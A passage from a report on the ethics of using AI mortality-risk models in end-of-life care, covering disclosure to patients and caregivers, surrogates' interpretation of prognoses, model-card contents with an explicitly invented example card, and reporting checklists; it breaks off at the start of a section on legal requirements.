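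Ravi Parikh, who helped develop the Pennsylvania algorithm, makes a similar argument in the Petrie-Flom Center's podcast *Dr. AI Will See You Now*. He compares a prediction to an X-ray or a laboratory result, one piece of information that may prompt a conversation but does not determine whether it happens. Doctors don't usually explain how each piece of information contributed to a prognosis. Parikh thinks consent might become necessary if algorithms began to trigger tests automatically. Nicolas Terry, a law professor, adds that hospitals use too many machines to notify patients about each one.

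But patients know when they have an X-ray and can refuse it, whereas software can calculate a mortality risk score without their knowledge. Cynthia Chauhan, a patient advocate with heart failure, says in the same podcast that she is a partner in her care. If she found out later that her clinicians had used AI, she would ask why they had not thought it appropriate to tell her.

Patients whose risk the model underestimates may miss out on a conversation because they are never flagged. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* argues that hospitals cannot assume patients accept the risk of worse care from a biased model, and should tell them about predictive AI and let them opt out. Opting out would not help patients with wrongly low scores, because they would not be flagged without a score either.

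Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) describes a framework by Michelle Mello and colleagues that starts from the principle that clinicians should disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. In surveys of US adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use. These surveys were about AI in general. A patient may want to know that a model was used even if it would not change their decision. Patients can decline a conversation about future care whatever prompted it, but they have a much stronger reason to want to know about a score if it is part of why their doctor advises against chemotherapy.

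In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians often don't need to tell patients about AI, but must get specific consent when the AI makes decisions instead of supporting them, or when patient data go to a third party. The line between supporting and deciding is not always clear. In the mammography experiment described earlier, many radiologists followed the AI's wrong suggestions even though the decision was theirs.

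To ask for consent after each flag, a clinician would have to explain that a model had predicted a high risk of death, before finding out whether the patient wanted to know. A hospital could avoid this by telling every patient, in a general notice, that it uses software to help staff decide whom to invite to talk about future care, and that patients can ask about it or opt out.

Clinicians should still be honest after patients have received the notice. If a flagged patient asks, "Why are you bringing this up now?", the doctor could truthfully answer that a review of the patient's record, including a computer estimate, suggested it was a good time to talk, and then ask whether the patient wants to hear more. The doctor should not say that everyone has this conversation unless that is true. A doctor who quotes the estimate or uses it in recommending treatment should say that it came from a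 model and how reliable it is for patients like this one.

### Online records and chatbots

Many hospitals let patients read their test results and notes online. If a mortality risk score appears there, a patient may see it before anyone asks whether they want to know it. The Stanford participants had an interviewer with them when they looked at another person's report, but a patient who finds their own score online may have nobody to ask about it.

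Patients could also misread the number. A score of 45 on Epic's index could look like a 45% chance of dying within a year, but the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Hiding the number may not be enough, because a note that a "high mortality risk" alert prompted a referral reveals much the same thing. Where the law allows, a hospital could keep scores out of the online record by default and give them, with an explanation, to patients who ask. Clinicians should write any note about the score assuming the patient will read it.

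A chatbot can give a prognosis to someone who has never discussed one with a doctor. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues think this could help people who want an individual estimate, since doctors often avoid precise figures or quote averages for everyone with the same diagnosis. They also warn that wrong estimates, or estimates without context, could cause psychological harm. They write that patients increasingly rely on AI for medical guidance, but they did not measure how many ask how long they have to live. They also did not study how chatbots word their answers, so the results don't show whether a patient would get a range, a single number or advice to speak to a doctor.

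The standards for a good conversation can also apply to a chatbot's answer. A chatbot should find out whether the person wants figures and, if so, give a range and say which missing facts could change it. Someone who asks only about a drug's side effects should not also get a survival estimate. But even a carefully worded answer can be inaccurate, and a chatbot may be unable to tell that the person is too upset to continue reading.

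Clinicians can ask patients whether they have looked up their prognosis or asked a chatbot about it. If a patient has, the clinician can go through the answer with them, check whether it was based on the right stage of disease and treatment history, and explain where the clinician's own estimate differs. A patient who isn't asked may keep a frightening number to themselves and make decisions based on it.

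## What caregivers should be told

A caregiver may be helping a patient who makes their own decisions, or may be the surrogate of a patient who no longer can. A woman who drives her father to chemotherapy and manages his tablets has no right to hear his prognosis unless he agrees. If he loses the capacity to decide and she is his surrogate, she needs the prognosis, because she can't choose between intensive care and comfort care without knowing the likely outcome of each.

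If a patient has named his brother as surrogate, the brother needs the estimate, and how much the patient's daughter hears should depend on what the patient would have wanted. Patients can also regain capacity. A man with delirium may be unable to weigh up an operation in the evening but able to the next morning, and he then takes back control of both the decision and the information.

Caregivers can see a prediction in online records before anyone has decided whether to tell them. A daughter who uses her father's password to check his appointments may find a mortality risk score before he does. A hospital that hides scores from patients by default should also hide them in relatives' accounts.

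### When the patient can still decide

Suppose a man with advanced lung cancer doesn't want to know how long he may live, but his daughter asks his oncologist. His right not to know doesn't entitle her to be told instead. The oncologist can ask him whether she may discuss his outlook with his daughter. If he agrees, the oncologist should warn the daughter that keeping the estimate from him may be hard, and that he may guess it from how she behaves. If he refuses, the oncologist can still listen to what the daughter has noticed, show her how to ease his breathlessness and tell her whom to ring at night.

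The daughter has good reasons to ask. In *Outcomes of prognostication in people living with advanced cancer*, one caregiver had given up a trip to Africa because of a relative's prognosis, and another said, "My life has stopped. I became a full-time carer." Someone arranging unpaid leave would plan differently for six weeks than for a year. The oncologist can explain this to the father when asking for his permission, but the choice is still his. The trainee family doctors interviewed by Postill and colleagues also insisted that patients should choose whether to know.

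A son may ask the doctor not to tell his mother that she is dying. The doctor shouldn't promise this, but should hear his reasons before speaking to her, because he may know something important, such as a past episode of severe depression. The doctor can then ask the mother how much she wants to know and whom she would like the doctors to talk to. If she says "talk to my son", the doctor can respect that. If she asks whether she is dying, the doctor should answer truthfully. When an alert has prompted the conversation, the doctor can avoid some of these requests by speaking to the patient before the family.

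Many patients ask about their prognosis. In *What Have You Been Told?*, 40 caregivers at an Italian home palliative care service reported that 37 of the patients wanted to know their diagnosis and 31 had asked health professionals about their prognosis before joining the service. They said 26 were aware of their prognosis when they joined, so at least five had asked and still didn't know. These patients had already accepted palliative care, and people who refuse it may be less willing to hear bad news.

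### Families that expect to hear first

In some cultures, relatives expect to hear bad news first and to decide how much the patient learns. *Exploring the Role of Practical and Emotional Death Preparation*, a study from Korea, describes family-centred caregiving as still prevalent there. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, a survey of 351 physicians and 325 surrogates, only about 7% of each group preferred decisions led by the patient, while 36% of the physicians and 44% of the surrogates preferred decisions led by the surrogate. This may be partly because patients who face decisions about life support are often too ill to lead them.

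A doctor should ask a patient whether she wants to hear her prognosis herself or leave it to her family. The custom of telling the family instead is only a guide to what people usually want, so a doctor who assumes from a woman's surname or language that she would rather not know may be keeping the truth from someone who wants it. Defenders of the custom can argue that insisting on telling the patient imposes one culture's idea of autonomy on someone who sees serious decisions as a matter for the whole family, but asking her still lets her leave the information to them. If she needs an interpreter, the doctor should use a professional, since a son who interprets can leave out whatever he doesn't want her to hear.

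### How surrogates interpret bad odds

Surrogates tend to interpret a poor prognosis too optimistically, though they interpret a good one accurately. Researchers in San Francisco gave 80 surrogates of intensive care patients 16 statements about prognosis and asked them to mark what each one meant on a probability scale. The median answer for "90% chance of surviving" was 90%. The median for "5% chance of surviving" was 15%, and a quarter of the surrogates answered 40% or more.

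The researchers then interviewed 15 surrogates whose answers followed this pattern. Their main explanations were a need to express optimism when the outlook was poor and a belief that the patient had qualities the doctor didn't know about. The statements were not about the surrogates' own relatives, so the study may not show how people respond in a real conversation. But it suggests that repeating a number more clearly will not always change what a surrogate believes.

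A surrogate sometimes has relevant information that isn't in the patient's record. A wife may know, for example, that her husband was walking two miles a day last month. But the model's estimate may already reflect other facts she has in mind. If the model uses age and kidney function, and she raises its estimate because her husband is young and has healthy kidneys, she is counting those facts twice.

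Two studies separated misunderstanding from disagreement by asking relatives for their own estimate of the patient's prognosis and for what they thought the doctor's estimate was. *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU* (Vick, Berger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 137 family meetings about patients who had been on a ventilator for at least ten days, and asked about the chance of surviving a year. *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis* (Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues, 2021) asked about recovery to independence, rather than survival, after severe brain injury.

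| Study | Relative's own estimate | What the relative thought the doctor's estimate was | Doctor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vick and colleagues, before the meeting (medians) | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| Vick and colleagues, after the meeting (medians) | 89.5% | 70% | 60% |
| Kiker and colleagues (averages) | 54% | 42% | 33% |

In the brain injury study, relatives were on average 21 percentage points more hopeful than doctors. Misunderstanding accounted for 9 of those points. The other 12 arose because relatives were more hopeful than they believed the doctor to be. Their reasons included faith in God, the patient's strength and the uncertainty of any prognosis.

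Doctors often mistook a family's disagreement with the prognosis for poor understanding. Families whose understanding they rated as fair or worse were more likely to hold a different belief, but not clearly more likely to have misunderstood. Low ratings from nurses were linked to misunderstanding, so a doctor who is unsure could ask the nurse.

The odds that a relative's survival estimate differed from the doctor's by at least 20 points were about three times as high for relatives from minority racial groups as for White relatives. Kiker and colleagues did not record what doctors had told each family, so poorer communication with some families could be part of the reason.

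Family meetings helped only a little. Afterwards, 42% of the surrogates in Vick and colleagues' study still misjudged the doctor's estimate by at least 20 points, and doctors misjudged the surrogate's estimate that badly in 40% of cases. Meetings with more of the 13 helpful behaviours the researchers counted, such as checking understanding and using the word "death", did not clearly leave less misunderstanding overall. Among the 78 surrogates who were at least 20 points off before the meeting, each additional behaviour was associated with about 1.7 points less misunderstanding, but this result was exploratory.

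A direct answer also helps caregivers understand what the doctor expects. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* describes an online randomised trial in which relatives of people with chronic lung disease saw an intensive care doctor respond to the question "What do you think is most likely to happen?" Relatives thought the doctor was more optimistic when the response was indirect or turned to the patient's goals. Doctors often turn to goals out of kindness, but they should answer the question first. Even so, about three-quarters of the relatives were more hopeful than they thought the doctor was, whichever response they saw.

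### When relatives disagree with the estimate

Suppose a 70-year-old man is unconscious on a ventilator, and a model estimates a 10% chance that he will be alive in a year. His wife, who is his surrogate, thinks the chance is 40%. His son thinks the doctors have given up. The doctor can start by asking each of them what they think the medical team expects. If the wife thinks the team's estimate is 40%, she needs a clearer explanation. If she knows it is 10% and doesn't accept it, the doctor should ask why and check her reasons against his medical record.

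The doctor should also consider that the estimate may be wrong. *Burying our mistakes* cites research suggesting that doctors tend to be too pessimistic about severe brain injury, and argues that their views about disability can influence what they recommend. By contrast, in *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care* (Douglas, Daly and Lipson, 2017), 54 doctors and 264 surrogates in intensive care both expected fewer deaths than occurred. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, surrogates predicted deaths in hospital better than chance but less well than doctors.

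The family and the doctor may not have to agree on the patient's chance of survival. The doctor can ask what the patient would want if the chance were 10%, and if it were 40%. If the patient would have refused months on a ventilator in both cases, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the answers differ, the family and the doctor can agree to continue treatment for a set time and decide beforehand what would count as improvement. A second opinion may also help. If treatment stops at once, the family can't learn who was right, as happens when doctors withdraw life support after cardiac arrest.

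### Why a survival estimate cannot stand in for the patient's wishes

A surrogate's task is to work out what the patient would choose, and a survival model does not predict that. As a rough simplification, a treatment is worthwhile to a patient if

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the amount by which treatment raises the chance of survival, *v* is how much the patient would value the life that followed, and *c* is the burden of the treatment.

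Suppose two men both have a *p* of 0.1 and a *c* of 5. The first would be glad to be alive even if he could never leave his bed, so his *v* is 100. Treatment is worthwhile for him because 0.1 × 100 is 10, which is more than 5. The second would find that life unbearable and puts *v* at 20. He would refuse treatment because 0.1 × 20 is only 2. Their survival predictions could still be identical. An ordinary survival model doesn't supply *v* or *c*, or even *p*, because *p* is the effect of treatment.

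The estimate still affects what a patient would want. Vick and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients became much less willing to continue life support when their chance of survival fell by 20 percentage points. A surrogate therefore needs to combine the prognosis with what they know about the patient, so they have a weaker claim than the patient to avoid the subject altogether. But they may not need an exact figure. Focus groups advising on a decision tool for surrogates of stroke patients wanted the numbers to be optional because they could cause distress, according to *Development and usability testing of Understanding Stroke*.

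Predicting a patient's preferences is separate from predicting survival and has its own ethical literature, including Ferrario and colleagues' *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences* (2022). A model that predicts preferences would have to be trained on what people wanted, not on when they died. Its output would still describe people similar to the patient. If a man had told his wife that he never wanted to live on a ventilator, that should count for more than what most men like him prefer.

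Surrogates may not follow a patient's values even after describing them. I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019) describes a randomised trial in 13 intensive care units. A web-based aid suggested a treatment goal based on surrogates' reports of the patient's values, and nearly all the surrogates chose a more aggressive goal than the aid suggested. They may have found it too painful to choose less treatment, or known something about the patient that the aid's questions missed.

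### Preparation, distress and bereavement

Knowing that a relative will soon die seems to help caregivers most when they are also emotionally ready for it. Wen, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Caregivers’ Death-Preparedness States Impact Caregiving Outcomes and Patients’ End-of-Life Care*, studied 377 family caregivers of cancer patients in Taiwan during the patients' last six months of life. Caregivers who knew the prognosis but were not emotionally ready felt more burdened and had more symptoms of depression than those who knew and were ready.

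*Associations of death-preparedness states with bereavement outcomes for family caregivers* (2022) followed 332 caregivers for two years after the patient's death. Caregivers who had known the patient was dying and been ready for the death had less prolonged grief, severe depression and regret about their decisions. Those who had only known were more likely to have strong regrets. But caregivers who had neither known nor been ready also had less prolonged grief and severe depression, so these results don't show that every caregiver is better off knowing.

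Hearing the prognosis from a doctor does not always make a caregiver emotionally ready for the loss. In *Factors of preparedness for loss from cancer among Taiwanese family caregivers* (2024), caregivers whom a doctor had told about the prognosis were more likely to be both aware and ready, but also more likely to be aware without being ready. Those with money problems were less likely to be emotionally ready, so help with wages or benefits may be as useful to some families as another conversation about the prognosis.

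Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. A Japanese survey of 9,123 bereaved relatives, included in *Psychosocial factors affecting the bereavement experience of relatives of palliative-stage cancer patients*, linked discussions about the end of life, especially early ones, with less depression and complicated grief. *The Relationship Between Pre-Loss Grief, Preparedness and Psychological Health Outcomes* found no clear link between relatives' preparedness for a death and their depression or anxiety. Among family carers of people with dementia, 57% felt very prepared in practical matters but only 29% felt very prepared emotionally, and formal discussions with professionals made no difference to either (*Practical and emotional preparation for death*). All these studies are observational, so the conversations may not have caused the better outcomes. Calmer people may find it easier to talk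 about death.

*Effect of Palliative Care–Led Meetings for Families of Patients* (Carson, Cox and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial closest to the use of a survival model. The trial randomised 256 patients who had spent at least a week on a ventilator. In one group, palliative care specialists reviewed a score that estimated the patient's chance of surviving a year, then met the family at least twice where possible. After three months, these patients' relatives were no less anxious or depressed than those in the other group. The relatives' average score for symptoms of post-traumatic stress was higher, at 25.9 against 21.3 on a scale from 0 to 88.

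That difference was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 9.10) and was one of several secondary results, so it may be due to chance. Families in both groups also met with their usual doctors, and the trial did not test the score separately. One possible problem is that families heard about the prognosis from specialists they had just met, since intensive care doctors attended only 9% of the first meetings.

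An earlier trial had a better result. Of the relatives who had a family conference before the patient's death and received a leaflet on bereavement, 45% later had symptoms related to post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% of the others (*Guiding intensive care physicians’ communication and behavior towards bereaved relatives*). The patients in that trial had all died, whereas many in Carson and colleagues' trial had an uncertain outlook. A conversation about dying may be easier to bear when death is clearly close.

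### What caregivers think of prediction tools

A display that oncologists could share with patients and caregivers was based on Chalkidis and colleagues' model, which predicts six-month survival as patients start a new line of cancer treatment. In *Patient and Caregiver Perceptions of an Interface Design*, Sloss, McPherson and colleagues (2024) showed the design to 20 people in eight individual interviews and two focus groups in late 2022. Thirteen had been caregivers, four had survived cancer, and three had done both. All had taken part in decisions about cancer treatment.

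Most of them liked the display. They thought it could help with decisions, make people feel less alone, and make it easier for oncologists, patients and caregivers to talk to one another. They also suggested changes, and stressed that an oncologist should share the display only with patients who want the information, and should guide the conversation.

These participants were looking back, and a caregiver whose husband is about to start chemotherapy may react differently to his survival estimate. The study also measured what people thought of the design, but not whether they understood it correctly. That matters because a caregiver, like a patient, could take a low chance of survival to mean that the drug won't help.

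In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, seven of 14 caregivers thought a model could help them understand what the patient's quality of life would be, and seven feared it could take away hope. One said that with such a prediction, the family might have declined an operation they had expected to give the patient another year. Another said they would stop trusting doctors who used a wrong prediction without telling the family it came from a model. Surrogates, like patients, should know when an estimate behind a treatment decision came from a model.

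In *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists*, Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at AI tools in palliative care more broadly. They interviewed six patients, four care-partners (caregivers), five clinicians, three bioethicists and four people who were both clinicians and bioethicists. They analysed the interviews using the ethics of care, an approach that gives moral weight to relationships and to people's dependence on one another.

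Participants in the study by Rhee and colleagues valued the doctor-patient relationship above an AI tool's performance, and thought people have intuition and a sense of nuance that AI lacks. They agreed that AI tools need oversight and that patients need to be taught about new ones. They also saw benefits, including greater efficiency and a more unified approach to serious illness. The researchers recommend that hospitals set up oversight committees, consider what only people can contribute to care, explain the tools to patients in advance, and use the data only for clinical care.

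The recommendations are sensible, but the study provides little evidence about caregivers. All the patients and care-partners came from one hospital clinic, and the researchers chose the professionals partly for their interest in AI. Four care-partners are too few to show how caregivers' views differ from patients'. Putting the relationship between doctor and patient first also leaves open what the doctor owes a daughter who provides most of the care, or a surrogate who has never met the doctor.

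## What a model card for a survival model should say

Much of what a hospital can tell clinicians, patients and caregivers about a model comes from the developer's documents. A model card is a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, data, performance, limits and risks. For a survival model, it is also the natural place to rule out untested uses, such as deciding who gets chemotherapy.

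### From a general template to hospital labels

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a paper posted online in 2018 and published in 2019. They wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups and conditions, so that a good average could not hide poor results for some people. *AID-RT*, a proposal for a radiotherapy model card, lists their template as the first and also includes IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Datasheets, which describe datasets.

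Mitchell's template suits any kind of model, so it leaves the clinical details to the developer. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for hospital staff. It includes a section on uses and directions and another on warnings. Staff can point to a written warning if someone suggests using a mortality score for another purpose, such as triage.

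The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US group that includes health systems and technology companies. The November 2024 draft of its *Applied Model Card Template* has fields for the target patients, out-of-scope uses, known biases, clinical risk level, maintenance and funding. Test results go under usefulness, fairness and safety, with a space to interpret each result.

The draft does not fully cover survival models. It has a field for the outcome but no prompt for the period or treatments that the estimate assumes, and it does not mention calibration. A line on patient consent or disclosure appears near the end, under "Resources", and no field covers caregivers. A developer could complete every field and still leave a hospital unsure whether a 30% risk of death refers to 90 days or a year.

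### An illustrative card

The card below is for an invented model that estimates the risk of death within a year and prompts goals-of-care conversations. The hospitals and all the figures are also invented. The vague entries in quotation marks come from a real card, in *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (2025), for a model of one-year mortality in chronic heart failure. That model belongs to Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, which was still validating it.

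| Field | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Clinical risk stratification and care prioritization" | To prompt ward staff to consider offering a goals-of-care conversation during the hospital stay. The patient can decline. |
| Users | "Clinicians, cardiologists, and data science researchers" | The patient's ward team and the palliative care team. Insurers, bed managers and other departments have no access. |
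| Uses ruled out | Does not replace clinical judgement | Not for deciding to withhold treatment or stop it, refuse intensive care, assess eligibility for hospice, allocate beds or end cancer screening. |
| Population | Adult patients | Adults on the medical wards of two city hospitals. Training data: 2019 to 2022. Test data: 10,000 patients admitted in 2023, only 120 of them under 40. Not tested in intensive care. |
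| Outcome and period | Mortality risk | Death from any cause within one year of admission, under the care that patients received at the time. The score does not measure the need for palliative care or the effect of any treatment. |
| Performance | AUC 0.81 | Of every 1,000 patients, 150 die within a year. The model flags 120, of whom 60 die and 60 live longer. It misses 90 deaths. |
| Calibration by group | "Bias mitigation methods were applied across gender and age subgroups" | Main language English (8,500 patients): 1,260 deaths predicted, 1,260 occurred. Another main language (1,500 patients): 190 predicted, 240 occurred. The model flagged 42% of the deaths in the English group and 29% in the other. Until the developers correct this, palliative care staff review the second group weekly without the score. |
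| Known risks | "Ethically approved for retrospective analysis; patient identifiers are anonymized" | If the albumin result is missing, the software fills in a typical value, which can hide severe illness. Staff may take a flag as a reason to give up on treatment, or the lack of one as reassurance. |
| Monitoring | Regular monitoring | Monthly: flags, missing inputs and conversations offered, by group. Quarterly: decisions to withdraw treatment from flagged patients, compared with similar patients before launch. Yearly: predicted and actual deaths, by group. |
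| What patients are told | Consent not required | An admission notice explains that software helps staff decide whom to invite to talk about future care, and how to opt out. Staff ask before giving an estimate. The score does not appear in the online record. |
| What caregivers are told | (left blank) | Nothing about the estimate without the patient's permission. If the patient cannot decide, the surrogate hears the prognosis, how uncertain it is and whether it came from a model. |
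| Responsibility | Contact the vendor | The head of palliative care owns the alert and can switch it off. The developer answers for the figures on this card. |

The Amsterdam card's stated purpose, "care prioritization," could cover opposite uses. A heart clinic might use the model to see high-risk patients first, while a hospital short of intensive care beds might use it to put them last.

The usual statement that a model should not replace clinical judgement rules out almost nothing, because a doctor who withholds an operation after seeing a high score can still say they used their judgement. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has better instructions for this field of the card. Developers should list likely misuses, describe situations that could cause confusion and suggest more suitable models. For a choice of treatment, a survival card could refer users to trial results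 or to a model that estimates survival under each option. For cancer screening, it could name a calculator that covers ten years or more.

The ethics entry in the Amsterdam model card covers the people whose records the developers used, but not the patients the model will score, who face different risks. The card has one entry that a clinician could act on, listed under identified failures. The model occasionally overestimates the risk for low-risk patients whose ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) is missing. A cardiologist who sees a surprisingly high score can therefore check whether anyone measured the ejection fraction. The entry would be more useful if it gave the size of the error.

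A model card should report how well the model performs on the decision its users face. In *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026) tested five models that predict how long a transplanted kidney will last. Across all recipients, the models had c-indexes of about 0.63. But when a kidney becomes available, a transplant team has to choose among a few candidates. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of people who had received kidneys from the same donor. The models picked the recipient whose kidney lasted longer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a goals-of-care alert, the card should report how many patients the model flags, flags wrongly and misses.

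Reporting calibration by group lets a hospital see which patients the model will disadvantage. In the invented example, the model underestimates deaths among patients whose main language is not English. It flagged 70 of the 240 patients in that group who died, but would have flagged about 100 if it had flagged the same share of deaths as it did among English speakers. If an entry on "bias mitigation" gives no results, a hospital can't tell from it whether the model has this fault.

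Nobody can check a one-year model's predictions until a year after they are made, so a fault introduced by a software update could affect thousands of patients before it shows up in the death figures. The card therefore includes faster checks, such as looking for a sudden change in the number of flags or for missing blood results. The quarterly check on withdrawal of treatment is included because *The PALLI-AI Framework* lists a rise in withdrawals after launch as one sign of self-fulfilling predictions.

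### Ethics statements in 2026 papers

Someone writing a model card will probably start from the paper that introduced the model, which may contain little about how the model could hurt patients. *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that gives a reasonable standard. Authors should consider the harm a technology could do when it works correctly, when it gives wrong results and when people misuse it. An accurate survival estimate can distress a patient who never wanted it. A wrong one can lead a doctor to stop treatment too soon, and an insurer could use either to refuse payment. The checklist requires less of papers on general methods that have no direct path to a harmful use.

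Among eight survival papers from 2026, Matsuura and colleagues go furthest in assessing harm, because they measure it in a specific decision. If a hospital used their models to choose between two candidates for one kidney, it would choose Black candidates about 30% of the time, White candidates about 64% and Asian candidates between 63% and 75%. Random choice would give every group 50%. The gap must be wider when the two candidates differ in race, since one of them always gets the kidney when both are Black.

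This harm can occur even when the models work as intended. Transplanted kidneys have tended to fail sooner in Black recipients, and the models learned that pattern. Using the models would add about two years of kidney function per transplant compared with choosing at random between the pair, though the researchers stress that real allocation is not random and the true gain would probably be smaller. A committee could weigh those figures against each other, but it could not do that with a general warning about bias.

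Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that a bad estimate could cause distress and that clinicians or insurers might misuse predictions to deny care, but they do not measure these harms. Armbruster and colleagues consider the decision whether to keep a defibrillator and note that the device may prolong a decline the patient does not want. They do not discuss in that passage what would follow if a wrong prediction persuaded someone to give up a device that would have saved them.

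Other papers mostly urge caution. In *Is Clinical Text Enough?*, El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026) predict death within three months for patients leaving a Paris hospital after treatment for heart failure. In their ethics statement, they advise readers not to treat predictions as certain, and recommend more testing, clinician oversight and clear communication of uncertainty. The statement names no decision that a prediction might affect. They also warn there that language models can be confident and wrong, which their results show much more clearly. About 11% of the patients died, but given the patients' test results and other coded data, one small language model predicted that all of them would die and another predicted that all of them would live.

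*GRAFT* (2026), which presents a general survival model, lists treatment planning and resource allocation among the decisions that such models inform, but does not describe how either could go wrong. It recommends checking predictions across groups of patients and keeping physicians in charge. Its most useful remark for a model card is that the model has trouble when 92% or more of the patients have no recorded event, such as a death.

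*SurvHTE-Bench* (2026) compares methods for estimating how much a treatment changes survival for different patients. It warns that too much confidence in algorithms could reduce human oversight and that uneven performance could widen health disparities. In *Survival In-Context* (2026), Seletkov, Hager and colleagues mention discrimination and unequal access to care. Their statement draws on one from an earlier paper by other researchers. Both papers are about general methods, so their broad wording is easier to excuse than that of a paper about patients with one disease discharged from one hospital.

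The ethics statement in *SurvFM enables tabular foundation models for right-censored survival prediction* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers only permission to use the data. But the researchers report in the results section that they did not evaluate calibration for individuals, the selection of treatment or usefulness in practice. Hospitals need to know this, and copying it into a model card would do more good than another call for responsible use.

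These eight papers are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common each kind of statement is.

### TRIPOD+AI and the PALLI-AI checklist

Reporting guidelines can prompt researchers to be more specific. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for papers about prediction models in any branch of medicine, covers a model's purpose, inputs, missing data and fairness across groups. Juan Mora-Delgado and two colleagues in Spain thought general guidelines left out much that matters in serious illness, and in September 2026 they published *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist of 22 items in seven domains. Each item has one version for researchers writing a paper and another for developers building a tool.

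| Domain, in plain terms | Items | What a paper on a mortality alert should report, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 3 | Which action a flag should prompt |
| Suffering and dignity | 4 | Whether the alert pushes care towards comfort or towards more treatment, and what each kind of error costs |
| Experience of patients and families | 3 | How seriously ill people helped to design it |
| Data and access to care | 3 | Whether the data show who needed palliative care or only who received it |
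| Communicating the prognosis | 3 | How the hospital prevents self-fulfilling predictions |
| Accountability | 3 | Who answers for errors and watches for hastened deaths |
| Outcomes | 3 | Whether care matched patients' goals, as well as how accurate the model was |

Mora-Delgado and colleagues tried the checklist on four published studies. These covered a deep-learning mortality model, the Mayo Clinic's hospital trial of palliative care referral, a language model that finds records of advance care planning, and a symptom-monitoring app. Of the 88 ratings, 10 were "reported", 32 "partially reported", 31 "not reported" and 15 "not applicable". None of the studies adequately reported safeguards against self-fulfilling predictions, who is responsible for errors, or who monitors the tool. They also didn't adequately explain how they handled data missing near death or who controls the data of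 people who have died.

The item on self-fulfilling predictions probably applied to only two of the four studies, because the app and the tool that searches records do not predict survival. The ratings are also based only on publications, and a hospital may well have someone in charge of an alert whom no paper mentions. Mora-Delgado and colleagues accept that such details tend to stay in internal files, and argue that researchers should publish them.

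Three people from one national palliative care society proposed the checklist, wrote its items and rated the studies themselves. No patients, caregivers, developers or regulators took part, and there was no formal consensus process, though the three plan one with 30 to 45 participants, including bereaved relatives. By their own grading, comparative studies support only 3 of the 22 items. Another 14 rely on observational studies, interviews and similar evidence, and 5 rely on argument. The three advise against using the checklist to score or rank tools.

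At least one item in the paper needs rewording. The paper says researchers should state that survival is not the sole stand-in for a patient's needs, but that developers should "refuse" survival as a stand-in altogether. A developer who took that literally could not build a mortality alert. Elsewhere, the paper accepts a mortality model if its developers justify the choice and check it by reviewing patients' charts, which is more sensible.

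### How completely vendors document their products

Hospitals buy many of their models, and vendors sometimes publish little about them. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical imaging products on intended use, development, ethics, testing and cautions for use. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. All 14 vendors described their product's inputs and outputs, but only seven summarised the method, five gave the location of the training data and three gave its dates. Products with no scientific publications scored lowest.

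Vendors may document imaging products better or worse than survival models, and they may tell customers more than they tell the public. But the missing dates would matter even more for a survival model, because without them a hospital cannot tell whether the estimates reflect outdated treatment.

### Who reads model cards

Few clinicians will read a model card on a ward round. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that clinicians lack the time, training and manufacturer information to check AI tools themselves, and that model cards are not yet widely used. A doctor with 20 patients to see will look at the model's flag and perhaps the line beneath it. On this view, a twelve-field card mainly protects the developer, who can later point to the warning.

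Supporters of model cards can reply that the important readers are the committees that buy tools and review their safety, because they have more time and can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor fills in the missing fields. The 2022 Stanford audit gives this some support, since all ten staff surveyed said that results for subgroups would affect their decision to use a model. But the survey asked about audit results, and ten people at one institution are a small sample. The European study does not show that committees read cards either. The reply is plausible, and hospitals could easily test it by recording which questions committees asked because of a card and whether the answers changed a purchase.

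Even a careful committee may read the card only once, before the purchase, so it should see the card again whenever someone proposes a new use for the score. Documentation should also be clear because, according to the European study, clinicians may otherwise refuse to use AI for fear of liability.

*SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, argues that traceable documents support accountability. For a survival model, hospitals could link each figure on the card to the test that produced it and keep old versions of the card. If a family later asks why doctors stopped treatment, investigators could see what the hospital knew about the model at the time.

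The hospital also has to enforce the card's restrictions. Excluding insurers from the list of users does little for patients if insurers still receive the score with the rest of the medical record.

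## What the law requires to be documented and disclosed

Since January 2025, US rules have required vendors of hospital record software to disclose much of the information that belongs on a model card. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. European law requires more documentation, but its main AI requirements for medical devices don't take effect until August 2028. A few US states require clinicians to tell patients about AI, though these laws are poorly suited to survival predictions.

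### The 31 facts

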